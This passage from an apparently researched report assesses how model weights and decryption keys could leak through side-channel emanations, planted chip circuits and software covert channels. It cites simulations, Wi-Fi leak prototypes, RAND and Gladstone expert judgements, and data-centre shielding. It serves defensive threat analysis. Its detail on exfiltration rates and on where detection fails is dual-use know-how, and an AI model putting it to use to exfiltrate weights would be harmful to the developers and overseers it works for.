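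An incomplete copy can also be useful. The attacker can keep the layers he has recovered and train the rest himself. For all three networks, the more layers he had recovered, the fewer labelled pictures he needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. He could also use a copy to find altered pictures that would fool the original. For the small classifier, the copy made from 5,000 traces worked as well for this as an exact copy.

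### Adding realistic noise

Qaiss and colleagues then added random noise, measured in the same units as the signal. The signal is the number of bits that change in a 16-bit total, so it cannot exceed 16. With typical noise of 4 units, copying the small classifier took about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000. With 8 units it took about 400,000, and with 16 units even 800,000 were not enough.

They couldn't measure the noise in BarraCUDA's measurements directly, so they simulated the attack at different noise levels until the success rate matched, and estimated the noise at 850 units. With 12.24 million traces, the simulated attack recovered 85.76% of the weights tested in the first layer and 76.39% of those in the second.

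According to Qaiss and colleagues, the BarraCUDA team got those rates by calculating each running total from the true values of the earlier weights, which a real thief wouldn't have. When the simulated attacker had to rely on his own guesses, and the target was a trained network, he recovered only 33.9% of the first layer's weights bit for bit, and 1.74% of the second layer's. Both conditions changed at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the drop. Some of the wrong weights may have been close to the right ones, but the attacker would still have very few exact second-layer weights to use in recovering later ones.

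Qaiss and colleagues say that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with noise. Their two successful cases don't establish this, because doubling the noise only doubled the number of traces. Under the usual rule, the number grows with the square of the noise, so copying the classifier at BarraCUDA's noise level would take between 4.5 and 9 billion traces. The BarraCUDA team recorded 20 million traces in 10 days. At that rate, recording enough traces on one device would take between 6 and 12 years. Several identical devices could share the work, but the classifier is a very small network.

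Horvath and colleagues report that their later attack needed an average of 100,000 to 300,000 traces per weight, compared with millions for BarraCUDA. By the same rule, even a hundredfold improvement would only equal cutting the noise to a tenth, whereas the simulated attack needed it cut to about a hundredth, from 850 units to about 8. Qaiss and colleagues reasonably conclude that better measurements alone are unlikely to be enough, and that a practical attack on a whole model would need new techniques.

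### What could change the picture

New techniques can make an attack much more effective. The first version of the simulated attack failed on VGG-11 even with 40,000 traces. An image model applies the same weights to many parts of a picture, and Qaiss and colleagues changed the attack to use the part where the numbers varied most. It then succeeded with half as many traces. Horvath and colleagues also improved their results by combining readings from several moments that depended on the same weight, which the simulated attack did not do. Intelligence services may have unpublished methods.

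The simulation also covered only arithmetic on 16-bit numbers with fractions, which Qaiss and colleagues note is what mainstream models usually use. Many edge devices instead store weights as 8-bit whole numbers and add up the products in a 32-bit total, which involves no rounding. The researchers acknowledge that such models may be easier to attack, but leave the question open.

But the number format of the running total matters as well as that of the weights. Horvath and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 1B, the language model they attacked, multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds the products in a 32-bit format. That format keeps 24 significant binary digits, and the product of two of Llama's numbers has at most 16, so the chip can store every product exactly. The additions can still cause rounding, but much less often, so rounding probably protects this model less than the simulated ones. Llama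 is protected in another way, because the graphics card adds eight products together before it stores the total.

Nobody has tested whether data also become less varied in the deeper layers of a language model. A language model may need to preserve more variety because it chooses among many thousands of tokens instead of a few labels, but it is also usually much deeper. Qaiss and colleagues note that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers, and they think their techniques are unlikely to work at that scale.

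### The limit on deliberate transmission

If a planted program or component sends the weights out deliberately, the main limit is the capacity of the channel. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which anyone can send data without errors over a noisy channel:

C = B log₂(1 + SNR)

C is the rate in bits per second. B is the bandwidth in hertz, the width of the frequency band available to the sender, which determines how quickly the signal can change. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, which is signal power divided by noise power. Log₂ of a number is the exponent to which 2 must be raised to give that number, so log₂ 8 is 3. The logarithm term reflects how many signal levels the receiver can distinguish despite the noise.

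With a bandwidth of 10,000 hertz and a signal as strong as the noise, the limit is 10,000 bits per second. Making the signal 100 times stronger than the noise raises the limit only to about 67,000, whereas 100 times the bandwidth would raise it to a million. By the same theorem, even a signal with a millionth of the noise's power could carry about 1,400 bits per second if it had a billion hertz of bandwidth.

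The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, has used this limit to design barriers for data centres. Its *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) gives the example of a model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each. Sending those 5.6 × 10¹¹ bits at 5 kilobits per second would take about 3.5 years. A typed page of 2,000 characters, at the Selectric bug's four bits a character, is 8,000 bits and would take 1.6 seconds at the same rate.

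The table extends this comparison to other secrets and rates. The figure for the architecture comes from the Edge TPU experiments, in which Kurian and colleagues checked up to 5,530 possibilities for each layer. Identifying one of 5,530 possibilities takes about 12.4 bits, so describing their largest model, which has 242 layers, takes about 3,000 bits, not counting the connections between layers. The figure for an adapted model assumes that the adaptation contains 0.1% as many numbers as the 70-billion-weight model it modifies.

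| Secret | Size in bits | At 1 bit per second | At 5 kilobits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 | 4 minutes | 0.05 seconds | under a millisecond |
| Architecture, 242 layers | 3,000 | 50 minutes | 0.6 seconds | 3 milliseconds |
| Typed page | 8,000 | 2.2 hours | 1.6 seconds | 8 milliseconds |
| Adaptation of a public model | 5.6 × 10⁸ | 18 years | 31 hours | 9 minutes |
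| 70 billion weights | 5.6 × 10¹¹ | 18,000 years | 3.5 years | 6.5 days |
| A trillion weights | 8 × 10¹² | 250,000 years | 51 years | 3 months |

The developer would probably have replaced the 70-billion-weight model several times before a thief receiving 5 kilobits per second had all of it. The thief could halve the time by rounding each weight to 4 bits, which might still give a usable copy. He could also use more servers. If 100 of them each sent a different part of the model at 5 kilobits per second without interfering with one another, the theft would take 13 days. A limit on each server or rack therefore doesn't protect a model unless it accounts for how many of them might be sending.

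Transmission would take longer in practice than in these calculations. MIRI notes that real devices never quite reach the theoretical limit, and a sender who wants to avoid detection may have to transmit weakly or only some of the time.

The difference between leaking a key and leaking a model is clearest on very slow channels. Suppose a program signals by changing a server's temperature, and the receiver gets one independent reading a minute with a signal 100 times stronger than the noise. The channel can then carry at most about 0.055 bits per second. At that rate, a 256-bit key would take 77 minutes to leak, and the 70-billion-weight model would take about 320,000 years.

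### Why natural leakage is counted in traces

These times assume that someone has arranged for the data to be sent in a form that is easy to receive, so applying them to natural leakage would be misleading. BarraCUDA recovered 9,564 parameters of 16 bits each from 10 days of recording, or about 0.18 bits per second. The chip's leakage isn't fixed at that rate, because each trace covered the model's whole run, including deeper layers that the team couldn't read. A better method might extract more weights from the same recording, but it couldn't recover weights that a deliberate transmitter had not yet sent.

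The size of the secret therefore matters less directly than it does for a deliberate sender. In the noise-free simulations, VGG-11 and ResNet-18 needed very different numbers of traces despite having similar numbers of weights. A deliberate sender would need almost the same time to transmit either model.

De Chérisey, Guilley and colleagues showed in *Best Information is Most Successful* (2019) that information theory sets a minimum number of traces needed to recover a secret. If the noise is random and independent of the signal, one reading can provide at most ½ log₂(1 + SNR) bits about the secret, so the minimum is the number of secret bits divided by this amount. This is closely related to the Shannon–Hartley limit, because a channel with bandwidth B allows 2B independent readings a second.

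De Chérisey and colleagues checked a refined version of the formula against real measurements of a chip running DES, an older cipher. They attacked the key in eight pieces of 6 bits each. The formula gave a minimum of between 107 and 243 traces, depending on the piece, and an ordinary correlation attack needed between 190 and 450 for a 99% success rate. The attack needed more traces than the minimum for every piece, but never much more than twice as many.

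The basic formula also gives a rough check on BarraCUDA. If each bit of the running total is equally likely to change or not, the number of changed bits typically varies by about 2. With noise of 850 units, the signal-to-noise ratio is then about 5.5 millionths, and each reading provides at most 4 millionths of a bit. Recovering a 16-bit weight therefore takes at least 4 million traces. BarraCUDA used up to 20 million, so better analysis of the same readings could reduce the number by a factor of about five at most. A larger reduction would require a stronger signal or more readings of each weight in every run.

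The formula makes the attack look easier than it is when the noise depends on the same inputs as the signal. In simulations by Brosch and colleagues, where parallel units shared an input, the attack failed on average when the signal-to-noise ratio fell below about 0.045. They present this as a general threshold, but BarraCUDA succeeded at a ratio thousands of times lower, so the ratio alone doesn't show whether an attack will work. BarraCUDA probably succeeded because most of its noise was unrelated to the inputs and averaged out.

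Capacity is also an imperfect measure of the damage a side channel can do, because it describes reliable communication, while a thief may need only a better chance of guessing. *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric* (2020) compares it with maximal leakage, which measures how much an observation can improve an attacker's chance of guessing something about the secret. Capacity never exceeds maximal leakage, but it can be smaller by an arbitrarily large factor. A low capacity is therefore less reassuring for a short password, which one lucky guess might reveal, than for a model with billions of weights.

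### Keys and architectures come first

A channel too slow for weights may be more than fast enough for a key or an architecture. Keys and architectures are much smaller than weights, so they take far less time to transmit deliberately. They are also easier to recover from natural leakage, because an attacker can often read the architecture from a single run, and a cipher's scrambling makes wrong guesses about the key easy to reject. Horvath and colleagues cite earlier attacks that recovered AES keys with an antenna in the far field, a much better result than their own with Llama's weights.

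A thief can also check a key by trying it on the encrypted file, since a wrong key produces gibberish. If he is missing 40 bits of the key, a computer can try all roughly one trillion possibilities. He has no such test for an individual weight, and guessing even a few thousand missing weights would be hopeless.

Lack of repetition is unlikely to protect a key, even though a server may need the key only while it loads the model, and needs the weights whenever the model runs. AES works on 16 bytes at a time, so a server that decrypts a 70-gigabyte file with one key uses that key more than 4 billion times each time it loads the model. An attacker couldn't necessarily record these operations separately, because they happen very quickly and partly in parallel.

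A key is much easier to protect than a model, however. Masking, a standard defence, mixes random numbers into a calculation so that the power draw no longer depends on the secret in a simple way. According to Brosch and colleagues, masking a neural network requires major changes to the hardware and a large supply of random numbers. A developer could mask the small circuit that handles the key far more easily than every multiplication in the model, and could change the key regularly. The thief would also need the encrypted file, which at 5 kilobits per second would take as long to send as the unencrypted weights, so he would have to steal it over the network or copy it from a storage device.

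## Studies of planted components and deliberate transmission

*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, October 2025) describes the closest modern parallel to the Selectric bug. The researchers, at Sorbonne University in Paris, added a small malicious circuit to a device, making it leak a model's weights through its own Wi-Fi transmitter.

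### Weights leaked over Wi-Fi

The attack targets edge devices that contain both an accelerator and a radio, such as smart cameras. The thief must be the company that designs or manufactures the chip, or someone who has hired that company. After the customer loads a model onto the device, a circuit planted in the chip hides a small part of the model in every Wi-Fi transmission. Ordinary receivers don't detect the hidden data, but a second Wi-Fi device within range can collect it. The thief never touches the victim's device and doesn't need to know the model's inputs, though the team assumes he already knows its architecture.

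With good reception, the thief had to receive the model only once. Fewer than one bit in 100 million was wrong, or about two bits in the largest model tested, and the copies were as accurate as the originals. The team calculated that a device transmitting constantly would leak 3,105 bytes a second. The smallest model, a compressed version of LeNet-5, would take 20 seconds to leak, and the largest, an image classifier called MobileNetV3-Large, would take just under two hours.

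With weaker reception, at about the minimum for reliable fast Wi-Fi, about seven bits in 10,000 were wrong, and every model except the smallest lost much of its accuracy. Receiving the model nine times and taking a majority vote on each bit solved this, but would make the longest theft take about 18 hours.

Barbaza and colleagues conclude that even large models on edge devices can leak within a few hours, but their largest model was only 22 megabytes. The 140-gigabyte language model described earlier is more than 6,000 times bigger and would take about 17 months to leak at the same rate. The circuit also sends data only when the device itself is transmitting, so a sensor that made one short transmission a minute would need six weeks to leak even the smallest model.

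A more serious gap is that the prototype had no accelerator. The team's board was too small to hold one, so they supplied the weights from outside. They tested the radio link thoroughly, but did not test copying weights out of a working accelerator's memory. A chip's designer could probably do that, since designers decide which parts of the chip connect to each other.

### What would reveal the circuit

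The circuit raised the share of the test chip's logic in use from 31% to 32%, and the team saw no appreciable change in power consumption. An owner could take a chip apart and photograph its layers, but that destroys the chip and requires a trusted design for comparison. Comparing the chip's power draw or emanations with those of a clean chip requires a clean chip, which the owner may not have. The most telling evidence would be a connection from the weight memory to the radio, which would show up in the design files, but the customer doesn't have those. A company that designs its own chips has the files, but a dishonest factory could change the design after receiving them.

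The other approach is to examine the transmissions. In *AI-Enabled Covert Channel Detection in RF Receiver Architectures* (2026), Abdelazim, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, from the same laboratory, trained a small neural network to detect hidden data in Wi-Fi signals. It was right more than 97% of the time with good reception, and about 90% of the time on average across good and poor reception. Leaking even the smallest model takes more than 60,000 transmissions, so an imperfect detector would have many chances to catch the leak. But Abdelazim and colleagues trained theirs on only four known ways of hiding data, including the one in the weight-stealing study. Barbaza and colleagues warn that such a detector could miss a new method.

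Data-centre accelerators usually have no radio and communicate through cables. A similar circuit in one of them would need another way to send the data out, so the Wi-Fi result applies directly only to edge devices.

### Channels that need only a program

A malicious program can also transmit without any added hardware, by changing how hard a computer's ordinary components work. *BitJabber* (Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos, 2020) used radio emissions from the memory. *PowerHammer* (Guri, Zadov and colleagues, 2018) varied the processor's workload to send data along the power line. *ODINI* (2018), an earlier paper from Guri's group, varied the workload in the same way to send data through the processor's magnetic field.

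| Study | Route | Highest rate | Further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | memory emissions | 300,000 bits per second, close to the computer | 100,000, through a 15-centimetre concrete wall |
| *ODINI* | magnetic field | 40 bits per second, at 5 centimetres or less | 1, at 1 metre |
| Guri and colleagues, desktop PC | power line | 1,000 bits per second, at the computer's cable | 10, at the electrical panel, with 4% errors |
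| Guri and colleagues, server | power line | 100 bits per second without errors, at the computer's cable | not reported |

These rates come from ordinary desktop computers and servers, and none of the three teams tested an AI accelerator. The rates also depend heavily on the equipment. When Zhan and colleagues repeated an older memory-based method with a cheaper receiver, 4.7% of the bits were wrong, compared with the 0.087% its inventors had reported. Newer methods aren't necessarily faster. RAMBO, a memory-based channel from 2024, worked from up to 7 metres away at its slowest setting but became unusable above 5,000 bits per second, according to BleepingComputer.

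At *BitJabber*'s top speed, sending the 140-gigabyte model would take 43 days, and the antenna would have to stay beside the computer throughout. The longest usable range was about 3 metres when the computer had a metal case and more than 8 metres when one side was glass. Zhan and colleagues say the signal stands out while the program is running, so a receiver tuned to the memory's frequency could detect it.

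Slowly changing magnetic fields can pass through a metal cage that blocks radio waves, but they weaken very quickly with distance. MIRI's survey lists *ODINI* at 40 bits per second at 1.5 metres, which combines the method's highest rate with its longest range. In the published tests, at least a fifth of the bits sent at that rate were wrong at 20 centimetres.

Other electrical equipment on the same wiring interfered with the power-line channel. Heavy calculation on the transmitting computer also sharply increased errors, and AI servers calculate heavily almost all the time. Guri and colleagues suggest monitoring the power line for hidden signals but doubt that this would be reliable. Software that looked for suspicious changes in workload would probably raise many false alarms.

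Each of these channels requires a malicious program that is already running on the computer and has access to the secret. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) lists ways to get such a program onto an isolated network, including infected USB drives, tampered products from a supplier and employees the attacker has tricked. Several of the real attacks it describes got in on USB drives, and one program, USBCulprit, also used the drives to carry documents out. A thief who can get a drive in and out of a data centre has little reason to use a radio signal.

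Hardware built to transmit would send data much faster than software alone. MIRI estimates that such hardware could send at least several megabits per second along a power line, thousands of times *PowerHammer*'s best rate. It also cites a laboratory experiment that sent 17 megabits per second as vibrations through about 6 centimetres of steel. Both figures are for purpose-built communication equipment, and MIRI gives no example of anyone hiding such equipment in a working data centre.

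### The typewriter and the server

Intercepting equipment in transit is probably at least as easy now as it was in 1976. The Soviets most likely altered the typewriters while their customs officers held them. According to Maneki, the NSA marked the crates of replacements as diplomatic cargo, which Soviet customs could not inspect. An AI company can't do that with its servers, which may pass through many firms and several countries. American intelligence has also considered tampering with equipment in transit. A leaked NSA catalogue from 2008 lists an implant for a Hewlett-Packard server, which agents would install by intercepting the machine on its way to the buyer. The catalogue describes the technique as ready for immediate delivery, but that doesn't show that anyone used it.

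Altering a chip is harder than bugging a Selectric, which a skilled technician could do in half an hour. The Sorbonne circuit has to be added when the chip is designed or manufactured. A separate component would be easier to install in a finished server, but it would need a connection that gave it access to the weights.

A planted component can get power more easily in a server than in a typewriter. The first typewriter bugs ran on batteries, and some later ones had a test point for checking whether the batteries still worked. A server has power around the clock, and an extra watt would be hard to notice beside an accelerator that draws about a thousand.

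How hard it would be for a planted component to send data out depends on what the data centre's operator has installed. The Selectric bug hid its short bursts among television broadcasts, and the electrical noise from a hall full of accelerators might also hide a signal. But the noise would make the signal harder to receive, and metal racks would block some radio waves. Signals could also leave through power cables and cooling pipes. MIRI thinks a guarded site could use inexpensive equipment to limit all these routes to a combined few kilobits per second, but nobody has yet tested MIRI's design.

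The listening post would be the hardest part to reproduce. In Moscow, the Soviets controlled the city around the embassy. A data-centre operator may control the surrounding land, and the software channels in the table work over a few metres at most or require access to the building's wiring. The thief would therefore need a receiver inside the fence, and probably an accomplice to put it there. This would be easier if the operator shared the hall with other companies, or if the local government wanted the model.

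The amount of data is the other major obstacle. The typewriters produced a few pages at a time, but a thief who wanted the weights might have to transmit for weeks. That would give the operator's sensors far longer to find the signal. A thief who needed only a decryption key would not face this problem.

### Management controllers and power equipment

Harris and Harris (2025), of the firm Gladstone AI, warn in *America's Superintelligence Project* that China could plant components in American AI data centres through their suppliers. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and data-centre executives. Harris and Harris are particularly worried about baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server's temperature, voltage and memory errors and keep running when the server is off. They report that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes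 70% of these chips.

The warning is difficult to check because Harris and Harris redact their description of what an attacker could do with a controller and cite a private communication as their source. They also say we should expect ASPEED to be a Chinese target already, but give no evidence that anyone has compromised its chips.

Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, describes how the security firm Binarly got past a check meant to keep altered software out of these controllers on Supermicro servers. Supermicro had already fixed one flaw in the check, but Binarly found a way around the fix. An attacker could use the flaws to gain permanent control of a server, according to heise online's *Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards*, which reported no evidence of attacks.

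Attackers do seem to have used a different flaw, which the security firm Eclypsium disclosed. A speaker on Eclypsium's podcast said he was fairly sure it was the first management-controller flaw on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities.

All of these are mistakes in the controllers' software. An attacker can exploit them after the server has been delivered, and a supplier can try to repair them. They don't show that any controller left the factory with a deliberate backdoor, or that a compromised controller could read a model's weights from an accelerator. An attacker who took over a controller might be able to send data over the server's network connections, and would then not need emanations.

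The evidence about power equipment is weaker. Harris and Harris write that most transformer substations contain Chinese components that could serve as backdoors, and that some Chinese-made transformers are known to have contained backdoor electronics. They support the second claim with a link to a news story. They also call the controllers that run power and cooling systems an underappreciated route for attacks, but give no example. They worry that the substations could be sabotaged. A transformer doesn't handle weights, so spying through one would reveal little more than the site's power use unless something inside a server was deliberately signalling along the power line.

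Harris and Harris also say that inspecting equipment on arrival would not stop an attacker who controls much of the supply chain. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence is to control every stage, from mining the minerals to installing the finished parts. They redact the techniques they say inspectors would miss, so outsiders can't judge their claim about inspection either.

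MIRI is more optimistic about inspection but unsure whether it would find a component hidden deep inside a legitimate part. Its survey also assumes an unusually cautious opponent, a data-centre owner who is secretly breaking an international agreement and loses if inspectors catch him even once. A foreign intelligence service would have less to fear because it could lose one implant and still have others. More than seven years after the first bugged Selectric reached Moscow, the Soviets were still adding new ones.

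## Judgements of security experts and intelligence officials

Some research on emanations cannot be published or is deliberately withheld, so RAND (2024) and Harris and Harris, of Gladstone AI, interviewed people who had defended AI companies or worked in intelligence to learn more. Both report a common view that emanations are too slow for stealing weights but could reveal keys. Harris and Harris, however, think some states may be able to steal the weights directly from emanations, but they do not disclose their reasons.

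### RAND's interviews and its five security levels

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them in security, and four others had worked at such companies. Six were government security specialists, six came from the security industry and two specialised in insider threats. The experts named in the acknowledgements include Chris Inglis and Anne Neuberger, both former senior NSA officials.

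The experts scored routes to theft from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility), then saw the draft scores and could object to them. Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the routes. The published scores are RAND's rough summary of these opinions, not exact averages. Readers can check the public examples RAND gives for each route, but they can't find out who said what or how many people commented on emanations.

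RAND sorted attackers into five classes according to the people, time and money they could put into one operation. It then defined a security level, from SL1 to SL5, for stopping each class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | 1 | days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1 | weeks | $10,000 |
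| SL3 | crime syndicates and company insiders | 10 | months | $1 million |
| SL4 | leading state agencies, in routine operations | 100 | a year | $10 million |
| SL5 | the most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 | years | $1 billion |

Insiders are an exception in the third class, because they have less money and expertise but already have access.

RAND recommends no protection against TEMPEST attacks below SL4, and at SL4 only against the simplest ones. This suggests that its experts expected mainly states to exploit emanations. But RAND also cites an experiment in which researchers used $3,000 worth of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room. A lone professional hacker could afford that equipment, but would still need the skill to use it and a place near the right computer.

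The experts disagreed more about the higher security levels than the lower ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

### Why keys are the likelier target

According to RAND, many people consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through a side channel, because the weights are so large and the channels are so slow. RAND doesn't say how many of its experts agreed. The measured limits on weight recovery support the view that a full leak is infeasible, at least for the published methods.

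Keys can be much easier to steal. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, gave the example of RSA, a widely used type of encryption, in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). RSA raises one number to the power of another, which computers do efficiently by repeated squaring and multiplying. In a simple version, the computer squares once for every bit of the key and also multiplies when the bit is 1. The two operations use different amounts of electricity, so anyone who records the power draw can read off the key.

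This attack is old, and programmers now know how to prevent it. But it worked because the RSA key changes which operations the computer performs, whereas changing a model's weights usually leaves the sequence of operations the same.

RAND counts an attack as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, so stealing a password is enough. Its examples of side-channel attacks include CIA microphones that picked up the sound of an Egyptian embassy's cipher machine from the office below, and a mobile phone used to work out a password from the sound of typing. None of these examples involved the theft of a model's weights. So although RAND includes TEMPEST among its 38 attack routes, its experts didn't necessarily think an antenna could pick up a model's weights.

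### Gladstone's redacted evidence

Harris and Harris spent a year on their investigation and interviewed more than 100 people, including special forces operators and people who had hacked for governments. They inspected a data centre in November 2024 with former special forces and intelligence personnel. They don't say how many of these people had worked on emanations.

They write that TEMPEST technology "may be far more advanced than is widely recognized", but redact the explanation and randomise the length of the redaction so that readers can't tell how much is missing. They also judge it "plausible" that some hostile states can steal weights directly through side channels "under certain conditions".

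They don't say which states, how likely this is or, most importantly, what conditions it would require. Their judgement covers a state that could read a trillion weights with an antenna outside the fence, which would make the published research a very poor guide to the danger. It also covers a state that needed months with a sensor hidden beside the chip and could copy only a small model, which would put that state only somewhat ahead of the university groups.

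The only supporting evidence they share is a live demonstration in which an attack reconstructed the architecture of a small AI model from the hardware's power consumption. They don't describe the hardware, the position of the sensor or the accuracy of the result. The demonstration is plausible because Maia and colleagues had done something similar at a GPU's power cable, and Gao and colleagues had used a processor's own power meter. But those results were already public, so the demonstration adds little, and it isn't evidence that anyone can recover weights.

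Harris and Harris also write that only the American security and intelligence agencies, with help from industry, can estimate the extent of the TEMPEST threat. If so, Harris and Harris's own estimate is provisional too. They want those agencies involved in designing data centres and accelerators from the start, which would make sense even if a state could steal only keys and not the weights themselves.

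### The view from published research

Adnan Siraj Rakin reaches a different conclusion in *Spilling the Neural Tea*, his 2026 essay for Computer Architecture Today. He rules out exact recovery of large models with existing side channels, and writes that complete recovery may be too ambitious even for a small vision model. The essay is a personal opinion, but it is based on published attacks. Rakin also has no obvious reason to play down the threat, since his own research on recovering weights has won recognition in the field.

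He is less reassuring about partial theft. He thinks an attacker could train a working copy with the help of rough facts about the weights, such as how many are zero, how many bits each one uses and whether each is positive or negative. He says such information is often sufficient, but cites no experiment that shows this for a large language model.

Rakin is writing about known attacks and Harris and Harris, of Gladstone, about secret ones, so their conclusions don't contradict each other. The disagreement is about how seriously to take abilities that nobody outside an intelligence service can examine.

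### The argument from secrecy

States may well be able to do more than published research shows. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so counting only the known cases would underestimate the danger.

States have also been years ahead of public knowledge. Differential cryptanalysis, a technique that could weaken most ciphers of its time, became public in the late 1980s. IBM had discovered it by 1974, when, according to RAND, the NSA already knew about it. Public knowledge of emanations lagged by about 40 years, from Bell Laboratories' wartime discovery to van Eck's 1985 paper. The Selectric bugs went undetected for nearly eight years.

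But the Selectric bug didn't rely on unknown physics. The Soviets' advantage came from engineering, patience and access to the typewriters. Clever analysis alone might not be enough to read weights from outside a building, since by the earlier calculation such analysis could have cut the number of traces BarraCUDA needed by at most a factor of about five.

A state would also need a better signal, most obviously from a sensor placed closer to the chip. The Selectric case therefore makes a hidden implant more plausible than a powerful antenna across the street. If Gladstone's "certain conditions" include an implant, its judgement is much less surprising.

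Someone could also use the argument from secrecy to support almost any claim about what a state can do, since secrecy would explain any lack of public evidence. A statement that theft is plausible under unstated conditions can't be shown to be wrong, so nobody can use it to judge how reliable the people who made it are. A testable prediction would specify, for example, the size of the model and the distance from which a state could copy it. The people who call theft plausible may still be right, and a company might reasonably spend some money in case they are, but it can't work out how much from their statement.

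### Easier ways to steal a model

Many experts expect thieves to break into networks or recruit insiders instead. The table gives some of RAND's 2024 feasibility scores for other routes.

| Route | Amateur | Crime syndicate or insider | Most capable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking employees | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Using exposed passwords or other credentials | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Exploiting known flaws in software that the victim hasn't updated | 3 | 4 | 5 |
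| Finding and exploiting a new software flaw | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Planting a backdoor in the access control system | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The scores apply to an average technology company with only basic security, so a well-defended AI developer would be a harder target. Still, an intruder who reaches the weights can copy the file directly, without reconstructing each number from noisy recordings.

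Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that China requires researchers and companies with any presence in the country to report the software flaws they discover to the government, which passes them to its hackers. He also described the SolarWinds attack, which investigators attributed to Russian intelligence. The attackers tampered with one company's software updates to put backdoors in 18,000 organisations. They targeted more than 200 of these more closely and had access for an estimated 14 months before anyone noticed.

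RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a serious danger. Nevo doubted that the head of an AI company could name 50 employees who were each at least 98% certain not to steal the weights. If each of 50 employees had a 2% chance of stealing them, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With 20 employees, it is about one in three. The calculation treats the employees as independent, and the 2% risk is illustrative rather than measured.

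More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), RAND consulted 20 experts through a workshop in May 2025, half of them in person. They consistently ranked human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and getting employees to talk, as the most serious threat. Side-channel attacks were one of the 44 attack routes the study listed. However, the study was about design knowledge, which an employee can pass on much more easily than a model's weights. It also shared two authors and most of its list of routes with the 2024 study, so it isn't a fully independent check.

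A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two security flaws at the company. One gave access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights out undetected. He said the company left the flaws unfixed for months after staff reported them, and he didn't know whether it had fixed them since. This is one person's account, but if it is accurate, a spy employed at OpenAI would not have needed to intercept physical emanations to steal the weights.

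The preference for easier routes can change, however. RAND points out that states develop attack methods once and use them many times, so a method that was expensive to develop may be cheap to reuse. An intelligence service that already has TEMPEST equipment and trained staff might try an emanations attack sooner than the total cost would suggest. Emanations would also become more attractive if a developer isolated its network and strictly limited access to the weights.

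Even a thief who needed only a decryption key might not use emanations, because hackers can steal keys too. Harris and Harris mention Chinese state-backed groups that obtained a key from Microsoft and used it to read encrypted data on the company's cloud servers.

None of these studies describes a real theft of weights through emanations. In 2024, RAND knew of one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked. It cites news stories about models from Meta and the French company Mistral, and doesn't suggest that emanations were involved. AI company insiders told Harris and Harris that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, but the published account names no model, thief or method. But a theft by antenna could have gone unnoticed, because it would leave nothing in a server's logs.

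## Shielding, filtering, emission testing and inspection in data centres

The most demanding public plan for protecting AI data centres, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), borrows heavily from Cold War methods. It proposes keeping model weights in rooms built like those that hold American intelligence secrets. Metal racks would block radio waves, special equipment would clean up the power supply, and inspectors would X-ray critical hardware. SL5 is the highest of RAND's five security levels, and the draft's goal is for AI developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current industry best practice falls short of SL5.

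Cold War engineers usually had to protect a few machines in one room. A hall of accelerators takes in megawatts of electricity and gives off nearly all of it as heat, so any shield around it needs large openings for air, water, power and data, and these openings cause most of the difficulty.

### Distance

A listener who can't get close receives a weaker signal. The American rule of 1951 called for 200 feet in every direction, whatever the equipment. Modern rules match the equipment to the distance. NATO's standard, SDIP-27, and its American counterpart, NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92, each have three levels. AG Neovo's *What Is TEMPEST*, a guide from a maker of computer screens, puts the assumed listener up to 1 metre away for Level A, about 20 metres for Level B and more than 100 metres for Level C. Test & Measurement Tips gives similar distances for B and C and equates those levels with the American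 Levels II and III. The emission limits for each level are secret.

Germany publishes its own version of the rule. The table below comes from *Availability of shielded devices* by BSI, the German information-security agency. "Level A" devices leak least and "Zone 3" devices most.

| Distance | Device needed for SECRET data | Device needed for CONFIDENTIAL data |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 20 metres | Level A | Zone 1 |
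| 20 to 100 metres | Zone 1 | Zone 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 metres | Zone 2 | Zone 3 |
| over 1,000 metres | Zone 3 | Zone 3 |

A data centre on its own land may control 100 metres or more on every side, while one in a city may control only a few metres. A company that rents part of a hall may have other tenants in the next row. Distance also does not protect against a sensor inside the fence or signals that leave along a cable.

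### How metal stops a radio wave

A radio wave drives electric currents in any metal it meets. The currents reflect part of the wave and turn much of the rest into heat, so the wave fades as it goes deeper. Engineers call the depth at which its strength has fallen to about 37% the skin depth:

δ = √(ρ / (π f μ))

Here ρ is the metal's electrical resistivity, f is the wave's frequency, and μ is the metal's permeability, a measure of how strongly the metal responds to magnetic fields. Each skin depth of metal weakens the wave by about 9 decibels.

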